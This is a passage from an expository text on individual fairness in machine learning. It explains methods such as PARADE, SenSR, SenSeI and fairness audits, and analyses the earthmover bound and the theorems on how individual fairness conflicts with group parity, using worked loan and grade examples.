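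PARADE reportedly reduces gaps in later classifiers by up to 2%, though results varied between datasets. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs, the accuracy gap between racial groups fell from 1.2 to 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs. For birds grouped by colour, the recall gap fell from 33.7 to 27.6 points with the triplet loss, but the 33.7 figure has a spread of 12 points over three runs.

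On CelebA, PARADE made the later classifiers less fair. The gap between skin tones in how often a photograph's nearest neighbour was of the right class fell from 12.2 to 8.5 points, but the gap in classification accuracy rose from 8.2 to 13.1. Accuracy diverged between lighter skin tones and the darkest one, which appears in less than 1% of the photographs. Dullerud and colleagues suggest that the penalty stopped the network from relying on skin tone, and that it had too few examples to learn what else distinguishes these faces. They propose showing it more photographs of such groups during training.

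An embedding without any gaps can still fail individual fairness. For example, four equally large clusters of loan applicants could lie on a circle of radius 1. Applicants who would repay are at the top if they belong to group S and at the bottom if they belong to group T. Applicants who would default are on the right if they belong to S and on the left if they belong to T.

Everyone's nearest neighbours belong to the right class, so K-close fairness holds. The layout is symmetrical and gives both groups the same average distances, so alignment holds. Each group spreads over two perpendicular directions, so uniformity holds too. Yet applicants from S who would repay are 2 away from those in T who would repay, the greatest distance possible on the circle. A lender could draw a horizontal line through the upper half and approve every good applicant from S and none from T.

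PARADE's correlation penalty would discourage this arrangement, but none of the three gap measures would show the improvement. An auditor would have to measure the distances within comparable pairs to find out whether the encoder treats similar people alike.

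## Training and testing a classifier against a learned metric

A learned metric affects decisions only when someone uses it to train or test a classifier. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) bases its approach to both tasks on field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers send employers CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. An algorithm can run a similar experiment on a model, using the fair metric to decide which changes to a person's file are allowed.

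### Searching for the worst comparable person

Their method is called SenSR, short for Sensitive Subspace Robustness. An inner step takes each person in the training data and searches for a hypothetical person who is close under the fair metric, has the same true outcome, and gets the worst prediction from the model. An outer step then adjusts the model to do better on these hypothetical people. Formally, SenSR solves

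min_h max_P E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)], over all P with W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε.

Here h is the model, ℓ is its loss on a person with features x and true outcome y, Pₙ is the training data and P is an altered version of it. W is a form of earth mover's distance, the smallest average of d(x, x′)² over all ways of turning one population into the other by moving people from x to x′. Each person's outcome must stay the same. Because ε limits the average, the search can move some people further by leaving others where they are.

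Nobody can search through all possible populations, but the problem has an equivalent form that deals with one person at a time:

min over h and λ ≥ 0 of λε + (1/n) Σᵢ max_x′ [ℓ(h(x′), yᵢ) − λ d(xᵢ, x′)²].

The number λ sets how heavily distance is penalized. In each round, SenSR takes a batch of people and searches for each one's x′ by gradient steps. It raises λ if the average move exceeded the budget and lowers it otherwise, then updates the model to reduce its loss on the x′s.

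Suppose the lender's model predicts repayment with probability 0.5r + 0.5n, neighbourhood scores n run from 0 to 1, and the fair metric gives n zero weight. Applicant 2, with r = 0.8 and n = 0.9, repaid the loan, and the model predicted repayment with probability 0.85. Changing n to 0 adds no distance under the fair metric but lowers the prediction to 0.4. Training on this altered version pushes the model to rely more on r and less on n. Once n has no weight in the model, the search can't increase the loss by changing it.

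SenSR compares predictions with the true outcome, so it mixes fairness with accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, separate the two by penalising differences between outputs. Their method solves

min_h L(h) + ρR(h),

where L is the ordinary average loss and R is the largest average gap D(h(x), h(x′)) that a search can produce while keeping the average distance d(x, x′) at or below ε. The designer chooses ρ to set how much fairness counts.

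Applicant 1, at (0.8, 0.2), shows the difference between the two searches. This applicant also repaid, but the model gave repayment a probability of 0.5. SenSR looks for a version of the applicant that does worse and finds one at n = 0, with a prediction of 0.4. SenSeI looks for any different output and finds a prediction of 0.9 at n = 1, which differs from the original by 0.4. SenSR detects most of the problem through applicant 2, who benefits from it.

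Yurochkin and Sun compared the methods on toxic comments. They made 50 versions of each test comment by swapping words such as "gay" and "straight", and learned the metric by removing the main directions in which such versions differ. An ordinary classifier gave all 50 versions the same label for 62% of comments. SenSR did so for 73% and SenSeI for 77%. Balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.4% with SenSR and 79.1% with SenSeI. But a simpler method that penalises differences between randomly swapped versions reached 76% consistency, and the results varied by more than 4 points between runs. A metric and a worst-case search therefore add little when someone can list the words to swap. They are more useful for data such as census records, where it is unclear what to swap.

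### The audit ratio

The same kind of search can test a finished model. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, start from a person x and take gradient steps that increase the loss minus λ times the squared fair distance from x. If the search ends at x′, the person's ratio is

ℓ(h(x′), y) / ℓ(h(x), y).

The audit averages this ratio over a sample of people. A value of 1 means the search found no comparable versions on which the model does worse, and a value of 2 means the loss doubles on average. Olson and colleagues reported ratios slightly below 1, which suggests that the search was imperfect, because an exact search can't reduce the loss.

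Maity and colleagues use a limit of 1.25, which they adapted from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and 1.25 is the reciprocal of 80%. The connection is only an analogy, because the rule applies to groups' selection rates, not to a model's loss on individuals.

A model fails only if the lower confidence limit for its average ratio exceeds 1.25. Suppose the average is 1.4 and the ratios have a standard deviation of 2. With 400 people, the lower limit is about 1.24 and the model passes, but with 1,600 people it is about 1.32 and the model fails. A pass may therefore mean only that the sample was small. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish between certifying violations, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, and screening, where it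 is to miss as few violations as possible. The test with the 1.25 limit is a certifying one. Their framework covers both, but it tests disparities between groups.

The ratio also measures something different from the Lipschitz condition. The log loss, for example, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss rises by a factor of 2.1. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises by a factor of only 1.3, although the probability falls by the same amount. In the loan example, applicant 2 has a ratio of 5.6 and applicant 1 a ratio of 1.3, yet applicant 1 is the one harmed by the weight on neighbourhood. A high average ratio suggests a problem, but an individual's ratio doesn't show how badly the model treats that person. An average can also hide extreme cases. If one person in 100 has a ratio of 20 and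 everyone else has a ratio of 1, the average is 1.19, which passes.

Longer searches find more violations, and the theory gives no general guarantee that a search of any given length will expose an unfair model. But if the fair metric gives some directions zero weight, nothing limits how far the search moves along them, and it may reach combinations of features that no real person has. Ratios are therefore comparable only between audits that use the same metric and search settings.

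The auditor needs access to the model's gradients, so the test suits an internal team better than a regulator. An earlier test in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) needs only the model's outputs, but it works only when the number of possible files is finite, as with the COMPAS data. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an audit that examines one case at a time and is designed to reach a verdict with as few queries as possible, but it tests group criteria and doesn't use a fair metric.

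### Results on income data

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* combines SenSR with a metric from EXPLORE, which fits a Mahalanobis distance to pairs labelled as comparable or not. The paper tests this combination on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn that much.

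Two measures in the table come from editing people's files. For spouse consistency, the researchers made two copies of each file, one listing the person as a husband and one as a wife, and counted how often both got the same prediction. For flip consistency, they made four copies, one for each combination of two genders and two race categories. The gender gap is the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women, in the income bracket where that difference is larger.

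| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Flip consistency | Largest gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.216 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.00 | 0.192 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.110 |
| SenSR, simpler metric | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.087 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE, without gender | 78.9% | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.084 |
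| SenSR with EXPLORE, using gender | 79.4% | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.084 |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.053 |

SenSR with EXPLORE, using gender, cut the gender gap from 0.216 to 0.084 and raised spouse consistency from 0.848 to 0.966, but it lowered balanced accuracy by 3.5 points. The SenSeI figures come from Yurochkin and Sun, who set ρ high enough to shrink the gap further, and balanced accuracy fell another 2.6 points.

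The projection row shows the limits of tests that only flip an attribute. Projection deletes the gender and race columns, along with one direction that predicts gender, before training an ordinary network. Flipping gender or race can't change the network's input, so the method automatically gets a perfect score of 1.00. But the data still include "husband" or "wife", and in the spouse test, changing that entry alters the prediction for about 13% of people. The gender gap also stays at 0.192, close to the ordinary network's, though the spouse test is more direct evidence that a proxy still affects predictions.

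The same warning applies to some mathematical guarantees. Zhang and Sun train networks that provably give the same answer when only the sensitive attribute changes. They start with a network that a verifier can prove fair, usually one with tiny random weights, and preserve the property during training with randomised response, a technique that hides true values behind random ones. The guarantee covers every possible input, and many models lack it. Zhang and Sun cite an earlier check of 25 classifiers in which a verifier found 19 unfair and could not reach a verdict on the other 6. But any model that does not take the sensitive attribute as an input also satisfies the guarantee, however it uses proxies for that attribute.

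Maity and colleagues ran their audit on the same data, after removing race and gender from the inputs. The gender difference in the next table is the average of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate, so 0 is best. The audit value is the lower confidence limit of the ratio.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Gender difference | Audit value | Failed audits, of 10 |
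|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7% | −0.151 | 3.68 | 10 |
| Projection | 82.5% | −0.147 | 1.66 | 9 |
| Reductions | 80.0% | 0.001 | 5.71 | 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | −0.074 | 1.02 | 0 |

The Reductions method trains a model to satisfy a group criterion. It nearly eliminated the gender difference but had a worse audit value than the ordinary network, perhaps because it balanced the groups by treating similar men and women differently. On the COMPAS data, Reductions slightly improved the audit value but still failed the audit every time.

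The projection model failed the audit even though it gives identical predictions to any two people at distance zero under its own metric. It learned its sensitive directions from the training data, whereas the audit learned them from the test data, and the two sets differ slightly. The audit also allows small moves in other directions, to which the network may be sensitive. SenSR trains against such moves, and it also had an advantage because its metric came from the same method as the auditor's. An audit with a metric from human judgments could have given a different result.

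### A metric made from the labels

In its EXPLORE experiment, *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* counts two people as comparable if they have opposite genders and the same income bracket, and as incomparable if their income brackets differ. No human judged any of these pairs. The model also has to predict income bracket, so the metric and the model are both learned from the same labels.

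This is a serious weakness if the labels reflect discrimination. Suppose an employer pays a man $55,000 and a woman $45,000 for the same work. They should count as comparable, but this rule labels them incomparable, so EXPLORE's training favors a metric that puts them further apart. The researchers then remove from the learned metric a direction that predicts gender, which may undo some of the damage but can't correct pairs that were mislabeled for other reasons.

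The rule also favours the method in the evaluation. The gender gap compares men and women in the same income bracket, and the metric is designed to bring those people together, so some reduction in the gap follows from the rule itself.

It also isn't clear that EXPLORE contributed much. The simpler metric in the table ignores the gender and race columns and one gender-predicting direction, and isn't trained on income labels. With that metric, SenSR had a gender gap of 0.087. With EXPLORE, the gap was 0.084, an improvement smaller than the standard error of 0.005. The gain in spouse consistency, from 0.934 to 0.966, is more convincing, but it disappears when the classifier doesn't use gender. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network seems to come from SenSR's training and from removing a few directions. The experiment shows that this training works with a learned metric, but it provides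 little evidence that the metric identifies which people are similar.

### How errors in the metric carry over

Even a metric learned from good judgments will contain errors. Theorem 3.3 of *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* bounds their effect on a model trained with SenSR. An adversary who moves people to comparable positions under the true metric can raise the model's average loss in the whole population by at most δ* + 2δₙ, where δ* is the lowest worst-case loss that any available model can achieve. If no available model is both fair and accurate, δ* is large and the bound is weak.

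The other quantity, δₙ, has several terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the training sample grows, and one that does not:

L δ_c R² / √ε.

Here δ_c R² is the largest error in any squared distance, R is the greatest distance between two people, and L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. More training data for the classifier leaves this term unchanged, so only a better metric can reduce it.

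Suppose L and R are both 1 and ε is 0.01. In the loan example, FACE, which finds sensitive directions from groups of comparable people, had a bias of about 0.014, which adds 0.28 to the bound. A bias of 1/3, which FACE can also have, adds 6.7, far too much for the bound to be useful when the loss can change by at most 1. Because the added term is divided by the square root of ε, a smaller budget makes the bound more sensitive to errors in the metric.

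The theorem assumes that the loss changes by at most L times the learned distance. FACE sets that distance to zero along the directions it removes, so the loss can't change along them. Taken literally, this means every candidate model already treats people alike if they differ only along those directions, which is much of what the training is meant to achieve. A designer could avoid this by keeping, say, a hundredth of the original distance in those directions, but L might then have to be 100 times larger, and the error term would grow with it.

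Errors in the metric also affect audits. Maity and colleagues simulated a metric that should have ignored the sensitive feature, then rotated the ignored direction by 5 and 10 degrees. The audit began to fail models for relying heavily on the legitimate feature, although it still classed zero weight on the sensitive feature as fair. Their bound on the effect of such errors grows exponentially with the length of the audit's search for violations. A longer search is therefore better at finding violations but gives a weaker guarantee that they are real.

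### From a sample to the population

A classifier that is exactly fair on its training sample can be unfair in the population because, as Rothblum and Yona point out, a small group may have no members in the sample. The classifier could discriminate against everyone in that group and still look perfectly fair on the sample. For example, a group that makes up 0.1% of the population has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 people.

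Fairness can also overfit to the examples that define the metric. Yurochkin and colleagues trained models to rate words as positive or negative, and wanted all personal names to get the same rating. When they built the metric from the same 94 names they used for testing, the gap between typically white and typically African-American names was 0.11 on the model's scale. It was 0.30 when they built the metric from a larger list of baby names, and 7.01 with ordinary training. But the gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" was 1.11 with the metric from the test names and only 0.23 with the metric from the larger list.

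Requiring exact fairness for the whole population can make it computationally infeasible to learn an accurate classifier. Rothblum and Yona prove this with two metrics. The first places everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, which imposes no restrictions. The second places each person at distance 0 from a counterpart with the opposite label, so a perfectly fair classifier must treat both people alike and is wrong half the time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two metrics. An efficient learner that guarantees exact fairness must therefore output a nearly useless classifier even under the first metric. These metrics are contrived, and the result does not rule out exact fairness for more natural ones.

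Their relaxed condition, approximate metric-fairness, applies to two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population:

P(|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α.

The allowance γ permits slightly larger gaps, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed even those. A classifier that meets the condition on a large enough sample very probably meets it in the population with slightly larger values of α and γ. Halving both increases takes about 16 times as much data.

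Counting violations makes the training problem hard to solve, so Rothblum and Yona instead limit the average amount by which pairs exceed their permitted distance. For linear predictors, this makes the problem convex. If the average excess is at most 0.001, at most 1% of pairs can exceed their permitted distance by more than 0.1.

The condition limits how many people can be treated unfairly relative to a large share of the population, though it doesn't guarantee fair treatment for any particular person. With an α of 1%, at most 10% of people can be treated unfairly relative to more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% relative to more than half of it.

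These limits guarantee little when comparable people are rare. Suppose applicants fall into 1,000 equally common profiles, with distance 0 between people who share a profile and distance 1 between all others. Only 0.1% of random pairs share a profile, and the metric doesn't restrict the rest. Every classifier therefore satisfies the condition at α = 1%, including one that gives opposite decisions to men and women with the same profile. A designer has to choose α well below the share of comparable pairs, which requires far more data.

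SenSeI compares each person with the hypothetical version of them whose output differs most, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how often a random draw pairs comparable people. Yurochkin and Sun proved that if the penalty R is at most 0.01, then at most 10% of people have a version within distance ε whose output differs by 0.1 or more. They also showed that R on a large sample is close to its population value. But these results apply to the true maximum, and for a neural network the gradient search may stop short of it, making the measured penalty too low and the model look fairer than it is.

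## When individual fairness produces demographic parity

The Lipschitz condition restricts pairs of people, not groups, so a lender can satisfy it and still approve one group far more often than another. Dwork and colleagues proved an exact formula for the largest possible difference in approval rates.

### The largest gap a fair classifier can produce

Imagine each group as a pile of earth, spread over the possible applicant files in proportion to how many members have each file. Both piles weigh 1. The earthmover distance is the least average distance that the earth must travel to turn the pile for S into the pile for T. If h(x, y) is the amount that moves from file x to file y, then

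d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y),

where the amounts leaving x add up to the share of S with that file, and the amounts arriving at y add up to the share of T with that file.

Suppose the fair metric obeys the triangle inequality and no two people are more than 1 apart. Then the largest gap in approval rates that any Lipschitz classifier can produce between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them. Individual fairness therefore guarantees approximate demographic parity exactly when this distance is small.

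Any plan for moving the earth pairs members of S with members of T, and a fair classifier gives the two people in each pair approval probabilities that differ by at most the distance between them. The groups' approval rates therefore differ by at most the average distance moved, and the plan with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. Finding the fair classifier with the largest gap in approval rates is a linear program, and finding the plan with the smallest average distance is its dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. Some fair classifier therefore reaches the limit.

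The loan example can be extended to two groups, S and T. In S, 80% of applicants have a weak repayment record of 0.3 and 20% have a strong one of 0.8. In T, the shares are reversed. The neighbourhood score n is 0.2 for everyone in S and 0.9 for everyone in T.

Under ordinary distance, applicants from S and T with the same record are 0.7 apart, and a weak applicant from S is 0.86 from a strong applicant from T. The plan with the smallest average distance moves 20% of the earth from weak to weak, 20% from strong to strong, and 60% from weak to strong. That average is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.86, or about 0.80. If n has zero weight, the first two moves cover no distance and the third covers 0.5, so the average is 0.30.

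The table shows fair rules that reach these limits.

| Metric | Strong, S | Weak, S | Strong, T | Weak, T | Approved in S | Approved in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 0.16 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3% | 83% |
| Zero weight on n | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |

Under ordinary distance, a strong applicant from S can have a 16% chance while a weak applicant from T has a 70% chance. The metric that ignores n rules this out, but learning such a metric only shrinks the possible gap. The remaining 0.30 comes from differences in repayment records, which the metric treats as legitimate.

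A lender can produce that gap without being hostile to S. With zero weight on n, the gap is 0.6 times the difference between a strong applicant's chance and a weak applicant's. Any lender that favours strong records as far as the metric allows will produce a gap of 0.30.

### What the limit depends on

The scale of the metric matters as much as its shape. Doubling every distance does not change the answer to any triplet query, but it puts weak and strong applicants at distance 1 from each other and raises the possible gap from 0.30 to 0.60. Small errors do less harm, because if a learned metric overstates distances by at most 0.05, the earthmover distance rises by at most 0.05.

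If the arbiter's distances violate the triangle inequality, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap in approval rates, but the largest possible gap may be smaller. In the earlier admissions example, the earthmover distance between the gifted mathematicians and the gifted writers is 0.6, but if an all-rounder who is 0.1 from both also applies, the two groups' admission rates can differ by at most 0.2. Distances above 1 can also make the limit too high, since no gap in approval rates can exceed 1.

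The formula also assumes that the Lipschitz condition uses total variation. For the stricter version based on ratios of probabilities, Dwork and colleagues proved only the upper limit and left the exact maximum open. In the loan example with zero weight on n, the ratio version lets a strong and a weak applicant differ by at most about 0.24, so the gap can't exceed about 0.15.

A similar result holds for accuracy. According to *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021), a Lipschitz predictor performs about equally well for two groups if the earthmover distance between them is small. If the groups are far apart, the paper recommends learning an embedding that brings them together, which is a step towards independence.

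*FairBED* (2026), a paper on fairness in deciding which data to collect, describes the same relationship in terms of inputs. If a model's predictions depend only on a chosen set of inputs, people with the same inputs get the same prediction whatever their group, and the difference between the groups' input distributions limits the gap between their predictions. Adding inputs strengthens individual fairness but allows predictions to reflect any group differences in those inputs. The lender could close the gap by dropping both the repayment record and the neighbourhood score, but it would then have no information about any applicant.

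### Forcing equal rates

Suppose the law requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate. The lender still approves strong applicants from T with probability 1 and weak ones with probability 0.5, for an overall rate of 90%. S reaches the same rate if the lender approves its strong applicants with probability 1 and its weak ones with probability 0.875. A weak applicant from S is then more likely to be approved than an equally weak applicant from T, by 0.375, although the distance between them is zero.

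With two levels of repayment record and zero weight on n, only rules that give everyone the same chance satisfy both conditions exactly. A third level can make other rules possible. If middling records are equally common in both groups, and strong and weak records are as unbalanced as before, the lender can give applicants with strong and weak records the same chance and those with middling records a different one. This is the same pattern as in Ilvento's odd tax system, and it's hard to see why a lender would want it.

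Under ordinary distance, the rule with 0.875 and 0.5 doesn't violate individual fairness, because the two weak applicants are 0.7 apart. So ordinary distance permits both the worst treatment of S and preferential treatment, and giving n zero weight rules out both. Whether parity conflicts with individual fairness therefore depends on the metric.

### Why neither condition is enough alone

Parity lets the lender choose which members of each group to approve. If it approves a quarter of T's strong applicants and a quarter of S's weak ones, both groups have a 20% approval rate, even though it rejects every strong applicant from S. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy when it is done to build a case against a minority. They also describe a milder version in hiring, in which auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but nobody checks that it invites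 the best ones. With zero weight on n, the Lipschitz condition rules out the lender's scheme, since strong applicants from S and T must have equal chances of approval.

Their second objection is subset targeting, as with the advertiser that reaches likely buyers in only one of two groups. Parity normally means that an outcome gives no information about a person's group. Here that is true of seeing the advert but not of clicking on it.

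The Lipschitz condition fails to produce demographic parity in a different way when a minority is concentrated in one part of the metric space. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to S and the other 900 to T, and the metric splits them into two distant clusters by credit score. The low-score cluster contains 90 people from S and 90 from T, and the high-score cluster contains 10 from S and 810 from T. A lender shows the high-score cluster an attractive loan and the low-score cluster a reasonable but less generous one.

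A lender that dislikes S can replace the second advert with a hostile message to drive customers away. The lender then loses 90% of S and only 10% of T without violating individual fairness, because it treats everyone in the low-score cluster alike. If the clusters are at distance 1, the earthmover distance between S and T is 0.8, so the theorem allows a gap of that size.

Adding exact parity to the Lipschitz condition is no solution either, because it can force everyone to have the same chance of seeing each advert. In the simplified case where all of S is in the low-score cluster, parity requires members of S to see the better advert as often, on average, as members of T do. The Lipschitz condition requires their neighbours from T to see it equally often. The high-score cluster must then see it equally often too, to keep T's average equal to S's.

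### Relaxing the condition between groups

Dwork and colleagues proposed two ways out, which they describe as fair affirmative action. The first keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, relaxes it between groups, and requires parity. It works in two steps:

1. Match each member of S to a probability distribution over members of T. The matches must together cover T almost evenly, similar members of S must get similar matches, and the average distance between people and their matches should be as small as possible.
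2. Solve the original linear program for T alone, with a loss function that also counts the losses from the matched members of S. Each member of S then receives the treatment of a counterpart drawn at random from their matches.

In the loan example, with zero weight on n, the first step matches strong applicants from S with strong applicants from T. It matches weak applicants from S with strong applicants from T three quarters of the time and with weak ones otherwise. If strong applicants from T get 1 and weak ones get 0.5, weak applicants from S get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, the figure that parity required.

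Suppose the lender gains 1 unit from each loan to a strong applicant and loses half a unit on each loan to a weak one. The table shows the lender's best results with ten applicants from each group.

| Requirement | Weak, S | Weak, T | Gap in rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition for every pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| Parity, with the condition relaxed between groups | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.0 |
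| Parity and the condition for every pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |

Strong applicants get a loan with probability 1 in every row. The lender would lose 2.5 units by fully satisfying both requirements, and relaxing the condition between groups recovers 1 of those units.

The method guarantees parity up to a chosen tolerance and the exact Lipschitz condition within each group. It also limits how much the condition can be violated between groups. For each member of S, the excess is the largest amount by which the gap in treatment between that person and anyone in T exceeds the distance between the two. The average excess over S is at most the average distance moved in the first step. In the loan example, the excess is 0.375 for the 80% of S with weak records and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.30, which equals the limit.

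Dropping all comparisons between groups would be much worse. If strong applicants from T were certain to get a loan and weak ones had a 0.5 chance, the lender could do the reverse in S. Both groups would have a 90% approval rate, and no pair within S would violate the condition, but the lender would be favouring the wrong members of S. Matching people to their nearest available counterparts discourages this.

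This repair also suits metrics whose distances between groups are less reliable than those within them. Shah's data on defendants, for instance, contained no comparisons between Black and white people. The lender can even solve the second step with T's losses alone, which gives it no say over S but may suit a lender that knows little about S. Dwork and colleagues left open how to handle several overlapping protected groups.

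### Changing the metric until the groups are close

The second repair keeps the Lipschitz condition but looks for a new metric, as close as possible to the old one, that makes the earthmover distance between the groups small. Any classifier that satisfies the condition under the new metric then has approximate demographic parity.

The argument for this is that the original metric may miss potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources. On that view, one of the strongest members of S is similar to one of the strongest members of T, even if their records differ. Dwork and colleagues note that some college admissions offices do something similar by adding points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

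The four applicants in the earlier example had records of 0.9 and 0.7 in S and 0.7 and 0.5 in T, so the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.2. If an injustice lowered every record in T by 0.2, adding 0.2 back to each brings that distance to zero and leaves the distances within each group unchanged.

No such shift works when S is 80% weak and T is 80% strong. If the new metric keeps strong and weak applicants apart within each group, it can bring the earthmover distance to zero only by placing S's weak applicants with T's strong ones and S's strong applicants with T's weak ones. That is absurd, so the designer has to accept a remaining gap or compress the distances within the groups.

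Both repairs can lead to the same decisions. The first treats a weak applicant from S better than a similar person from T and records the size of that exception. The second uses a metric under which these two people are not similar, so there is no exception to record. The first seems easier for outsiders to check because they can still see the original metric.

### What the incompatibility theorems prove

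Later work turned these examples into general results. The earthmover theorem shows that when two groups have very different features, some individually fair classifier has a large gap between them. Other individually fair classifiers, such as one that approves everyone with the same probability, have no gap. The theorem therefore doesn't imply the claim in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) that two such groups cannot have both individual and group fairness.

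Xu and Strohmer (2024) proved a stronger conflict in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* by excluding useless classifiers. They start with a finished model's predictions and look for the smallest adjustment, measured by average squared change, that gives every group the same distribution of predictions. The best adjustment moves each group's distribution to a kind of average of all the groups' distributions. With two groups of equal size, it averages the two groups' predictions at each percentile and gives the result to the people at that percentile in both groups.

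Suppose a college predicts grade averages, and its predictions average 3.4 for women and 3.2 for men, with the same spread. The adjustment lowers every woman's prediction by 0.1 and raises every man's by 0.1. A woman and a man who both had a prediction of 3.3 now have 3.2 and 3.4. The distance between them was zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires equal predictions for them whatever constant the designer chooses, and the adjustment violates it.

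The same thing happens with any partial adjustment along the best trade-off between squared error and parity. Going half of the way leaves the two students at 3.25 and 3.35. The theorem needs these conditions:

- The original predictions don't already satisfy parity.
- The adjustment has an answer for every possible prediction in every group, so the same prediction can occur in two groups.
- The distance depends only on the original predictions or qualifications, so people who differ only in group are at distance zero.
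- The adjustment is the best one for its level of parity, under squared error.

The proof also assumes that predictions vary continuously, so it does not cover the loan example, where the record has only two levels. The same conflict still appears in that example.

Adding noise doesn't help. If the noise averages zero, the two students' expected predictions still differ, and if both get the same noise, the distributions of their predictions differ. Xu and Strohmer also object to heavy noise in principle, because it turns decisions into a lottery in which qualifications hardly matter.

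The February 2026 review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues briefly repeats this argument. When the original predictions differ by group, parity requires an adjustment that depends on the group, so at least two people with the same prediction must get different results. They summarise the theory as showing the two criteria are incompatible except in trivial cases.

That is too broad. Suppose the loan files also record how long each applicant has held a job, the metric counts this as relevant, and its distribution is the same in S and T. If a lender's predictions depend only on job length and change slowly enough with it, they satisfy parity and the Lipschitz condition exactly, and they may be quite useful. The theorem shows only that the closest adjustment to a given model's predictions breaks the Lipschitz condition. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019)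 goes further, arguing that the conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly, not from opposing principles.

### How much parity a looser condition allows

Xu and Strohmer also studied a looser individual fairness condition, in which people less than ε apart must get outcomes less than δ apart. This allows slightly different outcomes even for people at distance zero. If the adjustment changes no prediction by more than L, two people who start within ε of each other end up within ε + 2L. Full parity is compatible with the condition whenever 2L is at most δ − ε.

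In the example with student grades, L is 0.1. With ε at 0.05, full parity is possible if δ is at least 0.25. If δ is only 0.15, the theory guarantees half of the adjustment, which reduces the difference between men's and women's averages from 0.2 to 0.1. In general, the guaranteed share of the adjustment is (δ − ε)/(2L), capped at 1.

They applied this to 20,454 law students and 1,994 US communities. When they set δ − ε to 30%, 60% and 90% of 2L, the guaranteed shares were the same percentages. This follows from the formula, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it. The values of L are more informative. For a linear model of the law students' grades, they estimated L at 0.959, so guaranteeing full parity would mean letting two students with identical original predictions end up as much as 1.9 apart. L is a cautious upper estimate of the largest change to any prediction, and most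 students' predictions may change much less.

Their account also shows that the two sides disagree about what "similar" means. The best parity adjustment treats similar people similarly if "similar" means having the same rank within one's own group. The Lipschitz condition in the theorem instead compares people's positions in the whole population. Dwork and colleagues' second repair in effect replaces this population-wide comparison with something closer to a comparison of ranks within groups.

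### Methods that aim for both

The review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues covers 16 works that address both criteria, most of which change how a model is trained. The usual approach adds two penalties to the prediction loss:

prediction loss + λ_G × (gap between groups) + λ_I × (inconsistency between similar people).

The designer sets the compromise by choosing λ_G and λ_I. In the loan example, giving weak applicants from S a chance of about 0.69 halves both the 0.30 gap between groups and the 0.375 difference between equally weak applicants.

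Other methods adjust a finished model's decisions. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes two that consider only groups. The reject option applies to uncertain decisions, those with scores in a band around the threshold. It approves everyone in the band from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone in it from the other group. If the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a disadvantaged applicant with a score of 0.45 gets a loan and an applicant from the other group with a score of 0.55 does not. The other method, for equalized odds, reverses decisions at random with a probability that depends on a person's group and original decision, so chance determines which individuals benefit.

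The paper's own variant of the reject option is also meant to preserve individual fairness. It compares people with copies of them that have a different sensitive attribute. The review describes this variant as computationally demanding. The review also lists a 2024 method by Small and colleagues that adjusts decisions with continuous functions and needs little computation.

The evidence for all these methods is narrow. The Adult census, COMPAS and German credit datasets each appear in about half of the 16 works, and only 56% of the works have public code. Most methods require everyone's sensitive attribute during training. The literature also gives designers little guidance on choosing the penalties, which set the trade-off between the two kinds of fairness.

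### Measured trade-offs

A 2022 thesis by Zhou, which Wu, Blume and Yeung summarise, tests the earthmover distance's role most directly. Zhou edited the Adult census data using a method that brings groups closer to parity. The larger the earthmover distance between the groups' features, the more individual fairness fell afterwards. Individual fairness was also more likely to fall when the distance came from a difference in the groups' averages than from a difference in spread. That makes sense, because closing a gap in averages means moving whole groups in opposite directions.

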